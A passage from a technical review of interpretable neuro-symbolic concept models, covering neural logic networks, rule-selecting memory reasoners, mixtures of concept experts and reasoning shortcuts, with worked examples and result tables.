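Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, make the final network identical to its rules, or nearly so. Their Neural Logic Network (NLN) has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, the same form as a rule read from a truth table. Each weight of an "and" node is between −1 and 1. A positive weight w is the probability that the node requires the concept, and a negative weight −w is the probability that it requires the concept's absence. The node multiplies one factor for each concept c:

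- 1 − w(1 − c) for a positive weight
- 1 − wc for a negative weight

In the paper's example, a node has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A red ball that is not heavy gets 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, and a green ball that is not heavy gets 1 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30. The node roughly represents "ball and not green", but it is hard to read while the weights are fractions.

After training, Perreault and colleagues therefore change every weight to −1, 0 or 1. Starting with the output layer, they set one weight at a time to either 0 or the nearest whole value by comparing the loss on the training data. Unlike the standard procedure for logic gates, this method bases each choice on how it affects the task. They then briefly retrain the remaining continuous parameters and delete weights that do not help. The example node's weights become (1, −1, 0), which means exactly "ball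 and not green".

For yes-or-no inputs, the network now computes each rule exactly, except that it attaches a probability to it to account for relevant facts missing from the data. Continuous features pass through soft thresholds, so near a threshold the rule still only approximates what the network computes. The same would be true of a soft concept bottleneck model, whose concepts have values such as 0.7.

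Perreault and colleagues tested NLNs on tables of data, not on images. They compared NLNs with XGBoost, which is accurate but hard to interpret, and with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which has similar "and" and "or" nodes but, like LogicCBM, ends in a linear layer.

| Dataset | NLN: F1 | NLN: rules | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 | 99.9% |
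| Chess endgames | 99.3% | 9 | 99.5% | 462 | 99.3% |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 | 87.9% |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 | 99.0% |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 94 | 73.9% | 692 | 66.9% |

In tic-tac-toe, the task is to tell from the final board whether X has won. The NLN found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was equally accurate but used hundreds of small rules, with the decision spread over the weights of its linear layer. On Monk's second problem, an artificial task with 15 known rules, the NLN recovered about half of them and RRL recovered none, although RRL had the higher F1 score. A linear class layer thus seems to make learning easier but the resulting model harder to read.

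Such rules cannot compactly express the balance scale problem, where the answer depends on comparing weight times distance on the two sides. An NLN could capture this only by listing all 625 cases. NLNs also learn slowly, partly because the procedure must evaluate the training data again for every weight it rounds.

Even an exact rule may not be the one a person expects. In one trial, the NLN found the three rows and three columns of tic-tac-toe but replaced the diagonals with the rule that X has won if a diagonal contains no O. This is correct for finished games because every winning line for O crosses both diagonals.

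Other rules fit the data without being true in general. On the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues merged five networks and found four rules that classify all 400 patients correctly. One rule is that anyone with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. The network follows this rule, which holds for every patient in the dataset, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys.

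## How can a network choose a different rule for each input?

A neural network can pick or write a rule for each input, and a symbolic part then evaluates the rule on the predicted concepts. The outcome of the rule is the prediction, so the two always agree, whereas a rule extracted from a trained network can disagree with that network. Using a different rule for each input also avoids the long rule that a class with many kinds of member would need if it had only one.

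### Writing a new rule for each input

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, present the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which writes its rules from scratch. It receives each concept in two forms: a truth degree between 0 and 1, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that can carry further information about the input. For each class, two small networks read every embedding:

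- The sign network outputs φ, which is near 1 if the rule should require the concept and near 0 if it should require the concept's absence.
- The relevance network outputs ψ, which is near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if it doesn't.

The rule joins the relevant concepts with "and". In the paper's example, a banana is soft, yellow and not round. The relevance network leaves out softness, since bananas can be soft or hard, and the rule becomes "yellow and not round".

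DCR then evaluates the rule on the truth degrees c alone, using Gödel fuzzy logic:

ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ), with ℓᵢ = min(max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ))

When φ and ψ are exactly 0 or 1, a required concept contributes c, a concept that must be absent contributes 1 − c, and an irrelevant concept contributes 1. The class score is the smallest of these contributions.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.7 for feathers and 0.6 for fur. If DCR produces the rule "bird if feathers and not fur", the score is min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4. If it treats fur as irrelevant, the rule is "bird if feathers" and the score is 0.7. The label changes from "not bird" to "bird" even though the concept probabilities are the same.

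On MNIST addition, DCR learned both the digits and the rules from the sums alone and reached 97.4% accuracy. Four systems that were given the addition rule reached 97.2% to 98.0%. On two other datasets, DCR scored up to 25% higher than interpretable models that use only truth degrees. In both datasets, the embeddings are designed to hold more information than the truth degrees. Since DCR evaluates its rules on truth degrees, the extra information must have affected the label through the choice of rule.

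A rule generated for a single input can also fit wrongly predicted concepts. In one artificial dataset, the first class requires three concepts to be present and the second requires all three to be absent. For one test example, the predicted concepts were "absent, present, present", which fits neither class. DCR generated a rule requiring exactly this combination and wrongly assigned the first class. A fixed rule for each class would have rejected both classes, indicating that some concept was predicted wrongly.

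Barbiero and colleagues summarize a class by collecting the rules that DCR produces for the training examples and joining them with "or". They concede that this summary may not match the model's reasoning exactly. A new input can get a rule that nobody has seen before, so people cannot check the rules in advance.

### Choosing from a memory of rules

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which is limited to a fixed list of rules that people can read before using the model. CMR treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and learns a small memory of rules for each. A rule marks every concept as positive (it must be present), negative (it must be absent) or irrelevant.

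Gradient descent cannot adjust such roles directly, so CMR stores each rule as a list of numbers. A small network decodes the list into three probabilities for each concept, one per role. After training, CMR keeps only the most probable role for each concept.

A second network, the selector, reads the input x and gives each rule s a probability p(s | x). The probability of the class is the average outcome of the rules, weighted by these probabilities:

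p(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) Πᵢ mᵢₛ

Here mᵢₛ is p(cᵢ) if concept i is positive in rule s, 1 − p(cᵢ) if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant.

Suppose the memory for "bird" contains two rules:

- Rule A: feathers and not fur.
- Rule B: feathers, with fur irrelevant. This could suit chicks, whose down looks like fur.

With feathers at 0.7 and fur at 0.6, rule A has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and rule B has 0.7. If the selector gives rule A a weight of 0.8 and rule B a weight of 0.2, the probability of "bird" is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.36. If the weights are swapped, the probability is 0.62.

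In their experiments, Debot and colleagues round the concepts to 0 or 1 first, to prevent leakage through the probabilities. The selector then matters only when the rules disagree:

| Feathers | Fur | Rule A | Rule B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | true | true | bird |
| on | on | false | true | depends on the selector |
| off | on | false | false | not bird |
| off | off | false | false | not bird |

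### Checking a property before deployment

Because the memory is finite, a program can prove facts about every prediction the model could make. The first step is to write the model as a logical formula, with a yes-or-no variable for the selection of each rule. For the two-rule memory, the formula is

(s_A ⊕ s_B) ∧ (bird ⇔ (s_A ∧ feathers ∧ ¬fur) ∨ (s_B ∧ feathers))

The first part states that the selector picks exactly one rule. A property is guaranteed if it holds for every assignment that satisfies the formula. "If bird, then feathers" is guaranteed because both rules require feathers. "If bird, then not fur" is not guaranteed, because the selector can pick rule B for an animal with feathers and fur.

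Debot and colleagues give the example "never predict 'apple' when the concept 'blue' is active". This constraint holds if every rule for "apple" that can ever be true requires blue to be absent. If a rule treats blue as irrelevant, a developer can change blue's role in that rule to negative. The guarantee holds whichever rule the selector chooses. With unrounded concepts, the probability of "apple" would be at most 1 − p(blue), so it would stay below 0.5 whenever p(blue) was above 0.5.

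The guarantee applies to predicted concepts, so the model can still classify a blue object as an apple if the concept predictor misses the colour. The guarantee can also depend on assumptions about which concepts occur together. Debot and colleagues verified on photographs of celebrities that the model never predicts "wavy hair" for a bald person. They set aside rules that require both baldness and blond hair, reasoning that these can never be true. But CMR predicts each concept independently, so it can predict both. The proof therefore needs an additional rule that a person cannot be both bald and blond, which the model does not enforce.

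Their checker tries every assignment, which is feasible for the 12 concepts in this test but not for 112. They suggest using standard verification software for larger cases.

### Which rules CMR learns

In every run on MNIST addition, CMR learned one rule for each of the 100 pairs of digits, and all the rules were correct. The memory had room for 20 rules per sum. In a second test, CMR had to tell odd from even digits printed in red or green. It learned one rule per digit and marked both colours as irrelevant.

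When the memory was too small, CMR merged rules. One merged rule for the sum 3 accepted a 1 or a 3 as the first digit and a 2 or a 0 as the second. It covered the correct pairs, 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but also 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the selector had to avoid the rule for the two incorrect pairs. After Debot and colleagues added the rule for 1 + 2 by hand and continued training, the merged rule changed into the correct rule for 3 + 0.

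The next table compares CMR with other models. In the second column, the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 are missing. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. The CUB figures cover only ten species and use a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | MNIST addition | Without 0 and 1 | CelebA | CEBaB | CUB (ten species) |
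|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with a neural task predictor | 97.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% | 83.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM with a decision tree | 96.7% | 77.6% | 49.6% | 83.2% | 51.8% |
| CEM | 92.4% | 92.9% | 65.4% | 83.3% | 57.0% |
| CMR | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% | 85.1% | 60.1% |
| Black-box network | 83.3% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 88.7% | 64.1% |

CMR has about the same accuracy as the best concept bottleneck model when the concepts are complete, and a much higher one when they are not. (The black-box network's low score on digits comes with a large variation between runs, so its training was probably unstable.)

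### Deriving concepts by rules as well

CMR explains how the concepts lead to the class but not where the concepts come from. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that rules also derive most of the concepts. Its model, H-CMR, predicts a few "source" concepts directly from the input. Every other concept has its own memory of rules over other concepts, called its parents. A selector uses the parents' values and an embedding of the input to pick one of these rules.

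The rules must not be circular, such as deriving feathers from fur and fur from feathers. H-CMR therefore learns a priority number for each concept, and a rule may only use concepts with a higher priority than the one it derives. If feathers have priority 3 and fur has priority 2, fur can have the rule "fur if not feathers", but no rule for feathers can mention fur. At prediction time, H-CMR starts with the sources and works through the graph, rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before using it in the next rule.

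The paper proves two theorems about this model. One is that H-CMR can represent every acyclic graph over the concepts, and no other graph. Parents always come before children in the priority order, so the graph can't contain cycles. Every acyclic graph has such an order, so suitable priorities exist for it. The theorem doesn't imply that the learned graph shows what causes what, and Debot and colleagues stress that they do not try to learn causes.

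The other theorem is that H-CMR can represent any yes-or-no classifier with just two rules per concept. The proof can use the rules "fur if feathers" and "fur if not feathers". One rule gives "fur" and the other "no fur" whether feathers is true or false, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them.

A person's correction to a concept can affect its child concepts by changing which rule the selector picks or by changing the outcome of that rule, but it cannot affect the concept's parents. In the example, confirming feathers can switch off fur, but confirming fur leaves feathers unchanged.

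Before any corrections, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as other models. With corrections, its accuracy improved far more than that of a network that predicts concepts independently. It also did at least as well as the stochastic CBM and the Causal Concept Graph Model, which passes information along a graph through neural networks. In this test, the simulated user corrected concepts in the order of H-CMR's own graph, which suits a model designed to pass corrections along that graph. When the order was random, the stochastic CBM did better than H-CMR on CUB. When the user corrected the most uncertain concepts first, H-CMR led on every dataset except a synthetic one.

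Developers can also write some of the rules themselves. On MNIST addition, Debot and colleagues made ten concepts sources and gave H-CMR rules that define 18 other concepts in terms of them. Accuracy then stayed high with few concept labels, because a label on a derived concept also helps train the sources through the rules.

The learned rules are easy to read, but many are not generally true. One rule for CUB is "black throat if not yellow throat", which is false for a bird with a white throat. A rule for CIFAR-10 is "hooves if long neck", which is false for a swan. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can be noisy but argue that this is not a problem, because only the selected rule has to give the right answer. That is reasonable for accuracy, but someone reading the memory to learn how the model relates concepts would also need to know when it uses each rule.

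### Replacing rules with other expressions

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) keeps the selector but lets it choose among formulas of any kind, called experts. In these terms, a standard CBM has one linear expert, CMR has a few logical experts, and DCR has in effect an unlimited number, since it generates a new rule for each input.

They introduce two new versions. The linear version learns several sets of weights over the concepts. The symbolic version learns equations in three stages:

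1. Train the concept predictor and the selector together with a small neural network in place of each expert.
2. Search for an equation that reproduces each of these networks on the examples that the selector sends to it, using only operations that the user allows, such as addition and multiplication.
3. Put the equations in place of the networks and fine-tune their numerical constants.

A user who wants simpler equations can repeat the search without training the selector and concept predictor from scratch.

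On images of a pendulum, the symbolic version learned the equation 8.00 sin θ + 10.00 for the horizontal position, where θ is the angle. This matches the true equation. In another task, each image showed two digits and an arithmetic operator, and only the digits were concepts. Three of the four experts learned exact multiplication, division and addition. The fourth computed the first digit minus 0.83 times the second, which is close to subtraction.

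The next table gives classification accuracy with one and two experts. The nine-concept version of AwA2 leaves out most of the animals' 85 attributes.

| Type of expert | Number | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | CUB, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules (CMR) | 1 | 95.3% | 74.1% | 0.5% |
| Logical rules (CMR) | 2 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear | 1 | 97.6% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
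| Linear | 2 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 70.0% |
| Symbolic | 2 | 97.0% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Neural network | 1 | 97.5% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| Neural network | 2 | 97.7% | 96.7% | 75.5% |
| Black box, no concepts | – | 97.6% | 97.6% | 81.7% |

CMR fails completely on the full CUB dataset. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to rules that join many concepts with "and", because one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. A linear score changes only a little when one concept is wrong.

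This cannot be the whole explanation. CMR's 0.5% accuracy among 200 species and its roughly 10% on CIFAR-10 are both what guessing would give, yet it did well with 85 concepts on AwA2. In another test, which used random subsets of the concepts in CUB and CIFAR-10, CMR's accuracy fell as the number of concepts grew. This confirms that the number of concepts matters, but long rules may also be harder to train.

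### How much does the selector decide?

Each rule in the memory is readable, but the selector is an ordinary neural network with access to the input. It could predict the class directly from the input and then pick a rule that outputs that class. The readable rule would then justify a prediction that the model had already made without the concepts.

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural classifier, whichever concepts it uses. Their proof uses a memory with three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To answer "yes", the selector picks the first rule. To answer "no", it picks the second if any concept is absent and the third if all are present. Debot and colleagues present this as a strength, since the model stays accurate when concepts are missing, but they concede that with these three rules the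 selector "simply becomes a proxy for y".

They reply that the selector is as interpretable as the rules it chooses from, so training should favour rules that describe the inputs they apply to. They call such rules prototypes. For each training example in the class, the objective includes an extra factor for each concept, based on its role in the selected rule. The factor is 1 if the role matches the concept's true value, 0.5 if the rule treats the concept as irrelevant and 0 if the role contradicts the true value. For a bird with feathers and no fur, "feathers and not fur" gets 1, "feathers" gets 0.5 and an always-true rule gets 0.25. For a chick labelled with both, "feathers and not fur" gets 0 and "feathers" gets 0.5. Training thus encourages the most specific rule that fits all the examples for which the selector uses it.

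This reply covers only members of the class, because the extra factor doesn't apply to other inputs. For those, the selector can pick any rule that happens to be false. CMR makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so with 200 species, the correct prediction is "no" for 199 of them.

The learned memories also show that the extra factor does not always prevent the problem. On the restaurant reviews, the memories for "positive" and "negative" each contained an always-true rule and rules that require the food to be both good and bad, so the selector can give either answer for practically any review. The same happened on CelebA when the model had only one concept. Debot and colleagues accept that those rules are not meaningful, although the model's accuracy remained high.

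The experiments with missing concepts show roughly how much the selector contributes. On MNIST addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, the concepts cannot distinguish these two digits. Exactly one of the two digits is a 0 or a 1 in 32% of pairs, and a model that relies on the concepts can then only guess between two sums. In another 4% of pairs, both digits are 0 or 1, and the best guess is right half the time. No model that uses only the concepts can therefore exceed about 82%. CMR reached 94.7%, so at least 12 points came from the selector's access to the image. The memory even contained the same rule for the sums 3 and 4, which requires a 3 and no other digit from 2 to 9, so the two sums get identical explanations.

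The contribution is larger on AwA2 with nine concepts. A single neural network given only the concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, probably close to the most they allow, because some animals share all nine values. Adding a second linear expert raised accuracy to 97.3%. The selector in this model chooses one of two experts for all classes together, so it adds only one bit of information about the image. If two animals have identical concepts, the first expert can favour one animal and the second expert the other. De Santis and colleagues describe this as compensating for incomplete concepts, but it also means that the concepts in the explanation do not determine the label for roughly a quarter of the photographs.

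A third piece of evidence comes from a test in which Debot and colleagues filled CMR's memory with the rules of a decision tree and did not let it learn any others. CMR was more accurate than the tree on the restaurant reviews, and they attribute the gain to the selector.

The objection is weaker when the selector has no information beyond the concepts. For the full version of MNIST addition, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the predicted concepts, not the image. CMR still reached 97.3% accuracy and recovered every rule. In the same test, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy to 100%. Both results depend on the concepts being complete, and they don't carry over to a selector that receives the input.

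A selector's choice can also represent a concept that nobody has named. In the task with two digits and an operator, choosing the multiplication expert amounts to recognising a multiplication sign. Someone who looks at the images assigned to each expert could discover this and add the operator to the list of concepts. This is harder when the selector separates species by a mixture of visual cues.

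De Santis and colleagues list the black-box selector as a limitation of their method because it hides when and why the model picks an expert. They argue that using a small number of experts at least limits how much information can bypass the concepts. In a test with heavily distorted inputs, a model that generates a new linear formula for each input still made large errors after a person had corrected every concept, while their symbolic version recovered much better. But the results on AwA2 show that even one bit of information can change many labels. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) goes further and classifies CMR's rule selection as a side channel.

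Removing the selector and answering "yes" whenever any rule in the memory is true could show how much a given memory depends on its selector. For the 100 correct rules of MNIST addition, this test would give the right sum whenever the digits are recognized correctly. For the restaurant reviews, it would label every review both positive and negative, because each memory contains a rule that is always true. None of the three papers on CMR, H-CMR and mixtures of experts reports such a test.

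## Do the rules ensure that a concept means what its name says?

In a neural classifier, "feathers" is only the name of an output. The rule "bird if and only if feathers" restricts how that output relates to the class label, but it doesn't specify what feathers look like. An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns this from concept labels. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are usually trained without concept labels, so a concept output can represent anything that satisfies the rules and produces the right class labels.

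*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if and only if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still stops in exactly the right situations and breaks no rule. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation mentions a red light that isn't there. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

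Such a wrong assignment of meanings is called a reasoning shortcut. Researchers had encountered individual cases since at least 2018, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic analysis. The benchmark suite rsbench, released a year later, contains tasks in which shortcuts can occur, from digit arithmetic to driving.

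Shortcuts also undermine formal checks. For instance, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner's guarantee that "blue" rules out "apple" is of little use if "blue" responds to something other than the colour.

### Eight readings of four digits

Takemura and colleagues treat the meanings of concepts as solutions to a puzzle. A network sorts images of the digits 0 to 3 into four groups, and each group must get one of the names 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the names for the 0s and 3s add up to 3, and that the names for the 1s and 2s do too.

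Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both constraints. Written as the names given to the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s in that order, they are 0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. Only the first is intended, so there are seven shortcuts. If different groups could share a name, there would be 16 valid assignments. Fixing the name of the 1s also fixes the name of the 2s and leaves two assignments, 0123 and 3120. (The paper's introduction puts this number at four, but its worked examples list two.)

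A set of constraints is shortcut-free if the intended assignment is the only valid one. Testing swaps can reveal a shortcut. In the example, swapping the names 1 and 2 turns one valid assignment into another. Takemura and colleagues prove that a shortcut-free set never allows such a swap, because a swap always produces a different assignment and a shortcut-free set has only one valid assignment.

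Constraints that rule out every swap of two names can still allow other shortcuts. Suppose there are three groups, and the constraints require only that each name be one more than the name before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments 012, 120 and 201 are all valid. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but rotating all three does not. If 012 is correct, the other two are shortcuts that a test of swaps would miss.

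Checking whether the constraints link all the groups together also doesn't show whether there are shortcuts. The rotation example has shortcuts even though its constraints link all the groups. In the MNIST-Half task, the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't link all the groups, yet only one one-to-one assignment fits. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would be sufficient.

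### Checking and repairing the constraints

Without a general condition, developers can search for shortcuts directly. Takemura and colleagues write the constraints in answer set programming, a language in which a solver lists every solution that a set of rules allows. The solver first confirms that the intended assignment is valid, then excludes it and looks for another. If it finds none, the constraints allow no shortcuts. Developers can run this check before training a network.

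If the solver finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a group that the shortcut mislabels and adds a constraint that gives the group its intended name. It repeats this until no shortcuts remain. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so seven rounds are always enough for the four digits, though in practice it needs only two, one for each pair.

Verifying a single shortcut is quick, but the other problems are hard in the worst case. Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Finding the smallest repair from a given list of constraints is NP-hard.

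Takemura and colleagues tested both procedures on eight rsbench tasks. Kandinsky uses patterns of geometric shapes, CLE4EVR uses scenes with simple objects, and the two OIA tasks are about driving. The solver stopped counting at 10,000, and the repair allowed groups to share names.

| Task | Groups to name | Shortcuts, shared names allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Constraints added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
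| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

Each search took about half a second or less. For the last four tasks, the constraints came from only two to eight hand-made examples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

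The repair results are less encouraging than they look. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure added as many constraints as there are groups, so the added constraints fixed every name directly and the original rules contributed nothing. The failures on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA are puzzling. Each round fixes another name, so the procedure should finish after at most 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, but the paper reports failure after 100. Takemura and colleagues link the SDD-OIA failure to NP-hardness, but that result is about finding the smallest repair, and fixing every name is always a valid repair. The software probably differs from the published procedure.

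The analysis also assumes that the network already sorts images into the right groups and that only the names of the groups are uncertain, whereas a real network has to learn the groups and their names at the same time.

### What determines the number of shortcuts

The 2023 analysis counts shortcuts without this assumption. Let g be a true combination of concept values, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The number of shortcuts is

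Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum runs over every α that the network could learn, and the final −1 removes the correct one. The count covers only deterministic shortcuts, in which each true combination always leads to the same reported combination. According to the formula, four things could lower the count: stricter rules, more varied training data, a training loss that rejects some wrong assignments, and a network that cannot represent them.

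The restriction on the network can matter most. Suppose an image shows two binary digits, and the label indicates whether they differ. A network that processes both digits together can map each of the four true combinations to either of the two that fit the label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. A network that applies the same function to each digit separately has only one shortcut, swapping 0 and 1.

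If a network is unrestricted and trained only on labels, a task is free of shortcuts only if each label in the data fits exactly one combination of concepts. Otherwise the network could report the wrong one of two combinations that share a label. The animal example meets this condition because, under both rules, each label allows only one combination of feathers and fur. But a lookup table from labels to concepts would then give the same explanation. The rules can therefore guarantee the right concepts for such a network only when the concepts add no information to the label.

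Addition avoids this dilemma because the same function classifies both images. Many pairs of digits have the same sum, but when both images show the same digit, the sum determines that digit. If the sum is 8, both must be 4s. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that low label error implies low concept error under this kind of condition. The guarantee is loose, however, because with two images the bound on concept error grows with the square root of the label error. A label error of 1% therefore allows a concept error on the order of 10%.

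The overview also notes that the count is the same for every method that applies the rules exactly, whether it uses probabilities or fuzzy logic. Takemura and Inoue conclude from their experiments that how a method connects rules to the network is critical for avoiding shortcuts. These findings are compatible because the count is the number of wrong solutions that fit the labels perfectly, while the method influences which solution training reaches.

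### When the model learns the rules as well

The problem is worse when the model must also learn the rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn the concepts and the task predictor together from class labels. Such a model can learn a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but still combine to give the right labels.

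In their example, the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three kinds of training pair, all correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

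Learned concepts have no names until a person matches them to known properties, so a model that swaps all 3s and 7s and adjusts its rule to match is not wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call a model's semantics "intended" if the concepts are correct apart from reordering and one-to-one renaming, and the rule reverses those changes. Any other combination of concepts and rule that fits the labels perfectly is a joint shortcut.

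For digits from 0 to 4, they report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. A count by hand gives 179 ordinary shortcuts and about 58 million joint ones, assuming that one function reads both digits, all pairs occur in training, and the rule can be any table. In both counts, learning the rule multiplies the number of wrong solutions by more than a thousand.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model has the intended semantics if all of the following hold:

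- The input always reveals the true concepts, and the true concepts determine the label.
- The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts.
- The model never becomes more confident in a label by dividing its probability between concept combinations that lead to different labels.
- The model fits the distribution of labels perfectly.

The second condition is harder to meet. It holds for adding two digits but not for telling whether their sum is odd. The next table compares the two tasks using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible before scoring.

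| Model | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| CBM without concept labels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Learned truth table with probabilistic logic | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble based on the learned truth table | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On the odd-or-even task, models predict the labels almost perfectly but get most of the concepts wrong. This is true even of DeepProbLog, which is given the correct rule. The learned rules are no better than chance. The Deep Concept Reasoner learned digits and rules from sums alone, but this is weak evidence about other tasks because addition has no joint shortcuts.

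A further test trained a concept bottleneck model without any even–odd pairs and then measured its labels on exactly those pairs.

| Extra supervision | Labels on familiar kinds of pair | Labels on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone were not enough because the model still had to infer the rule's output for combinations of concepts that were not in the training data. Ordinary concept bottleneck models have the same problem. Their concept labels tie each concept to its name, but the task predictor can still learn a rule that works only for the combinations in the training data.

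### Why independent concepts cannot express doubt

If the data don't determine what a concept means, a good model's predictions would at least reflect that uncertainty. Suppose there is a pedestrian in front of the car and no red light. Two readings fit the rule, "pedestrian only" and "red light only". A model that reflected the ambiguity would give each a probability of 0.5. Both readings require the car to stop, so the model would give stopping a probability of 1 while leaving the reason uncertain.

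A model that predicts concepts independently cannot represent this state. If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to "neither", so the probability of stopping is only 0.75. In general, with probabilities p and q for the two concepts, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which reaches 1 only if p or q is 1. Training on the label therefore pushes the network to become certain of at least one concept, whether or not it is the right one.

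Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with the two binary digits labelled by whether they differ. Giving each digit a probability of 0.5 lowers the probability of the right label to 0.5. According to the overview, they prove that the independence assumption prevents models from detecting their own shortcuts under most rules. In their work on prediction sets, Bortolotti and colleagues also note that affected models predict wrong concepts with confidence even when their labels are accurate.

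Dropping the independence assumption is necessary but not sufficient for a model to express uncertainty between the two readings. Without the assumption, the model can divide its probability between them, but it fits the labels equally well if it commits to either one. Training must therefore include something else that favours uncertainty.

### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the four-digit puzzle, two labels are enough to single out the intended assignment. Takemura and colleagues show that, in general, with r possible names and k shortcuts, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, which is 1.5 here and rounds up to two. So few labels are enough only if the network has already sorted the images. A flexible network that reads the whole input at once can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to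 label every combination. Large pretrained models can supply labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

Prototypes reduce the number of concept labels needed. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), whose method the overview describes, average the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples for each concept, and the network then assigns concepts to an input according to how close it is to each average. They prove that this lowers the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept labelling does, provided that examples of each concept form separate clusters inside the network. This condition is plausible for digits but less so for concepts without a distinctive appearance.

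Adding a constraint requires no concept labels, but someone has to find a suitable constraint. For the car, the overview suggests the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. With this rule, if the data show pedestrians in front of green lights, the network can no longer classify those pedestrians as red lights. This approach doesn't work for addition, because any extra rule would change what addition means.

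A second task with the same concepts can also act as a constraint, but it is easy to misjudge how many unintended readings it rules out. The overview considers a training set with two pairs of digits, 4 and 5 and then 3 and 2, and wrongly claims that supplying both the sum and the product leaves only the intended reading. Neither label depends on the order of the digits, so a network that swaps 4 with 5 still gets 9 and 20. Adding a third label, for whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the remaining shortcuts. An automatic check like Takemura and colleagues' would have caught the overview's mistake.

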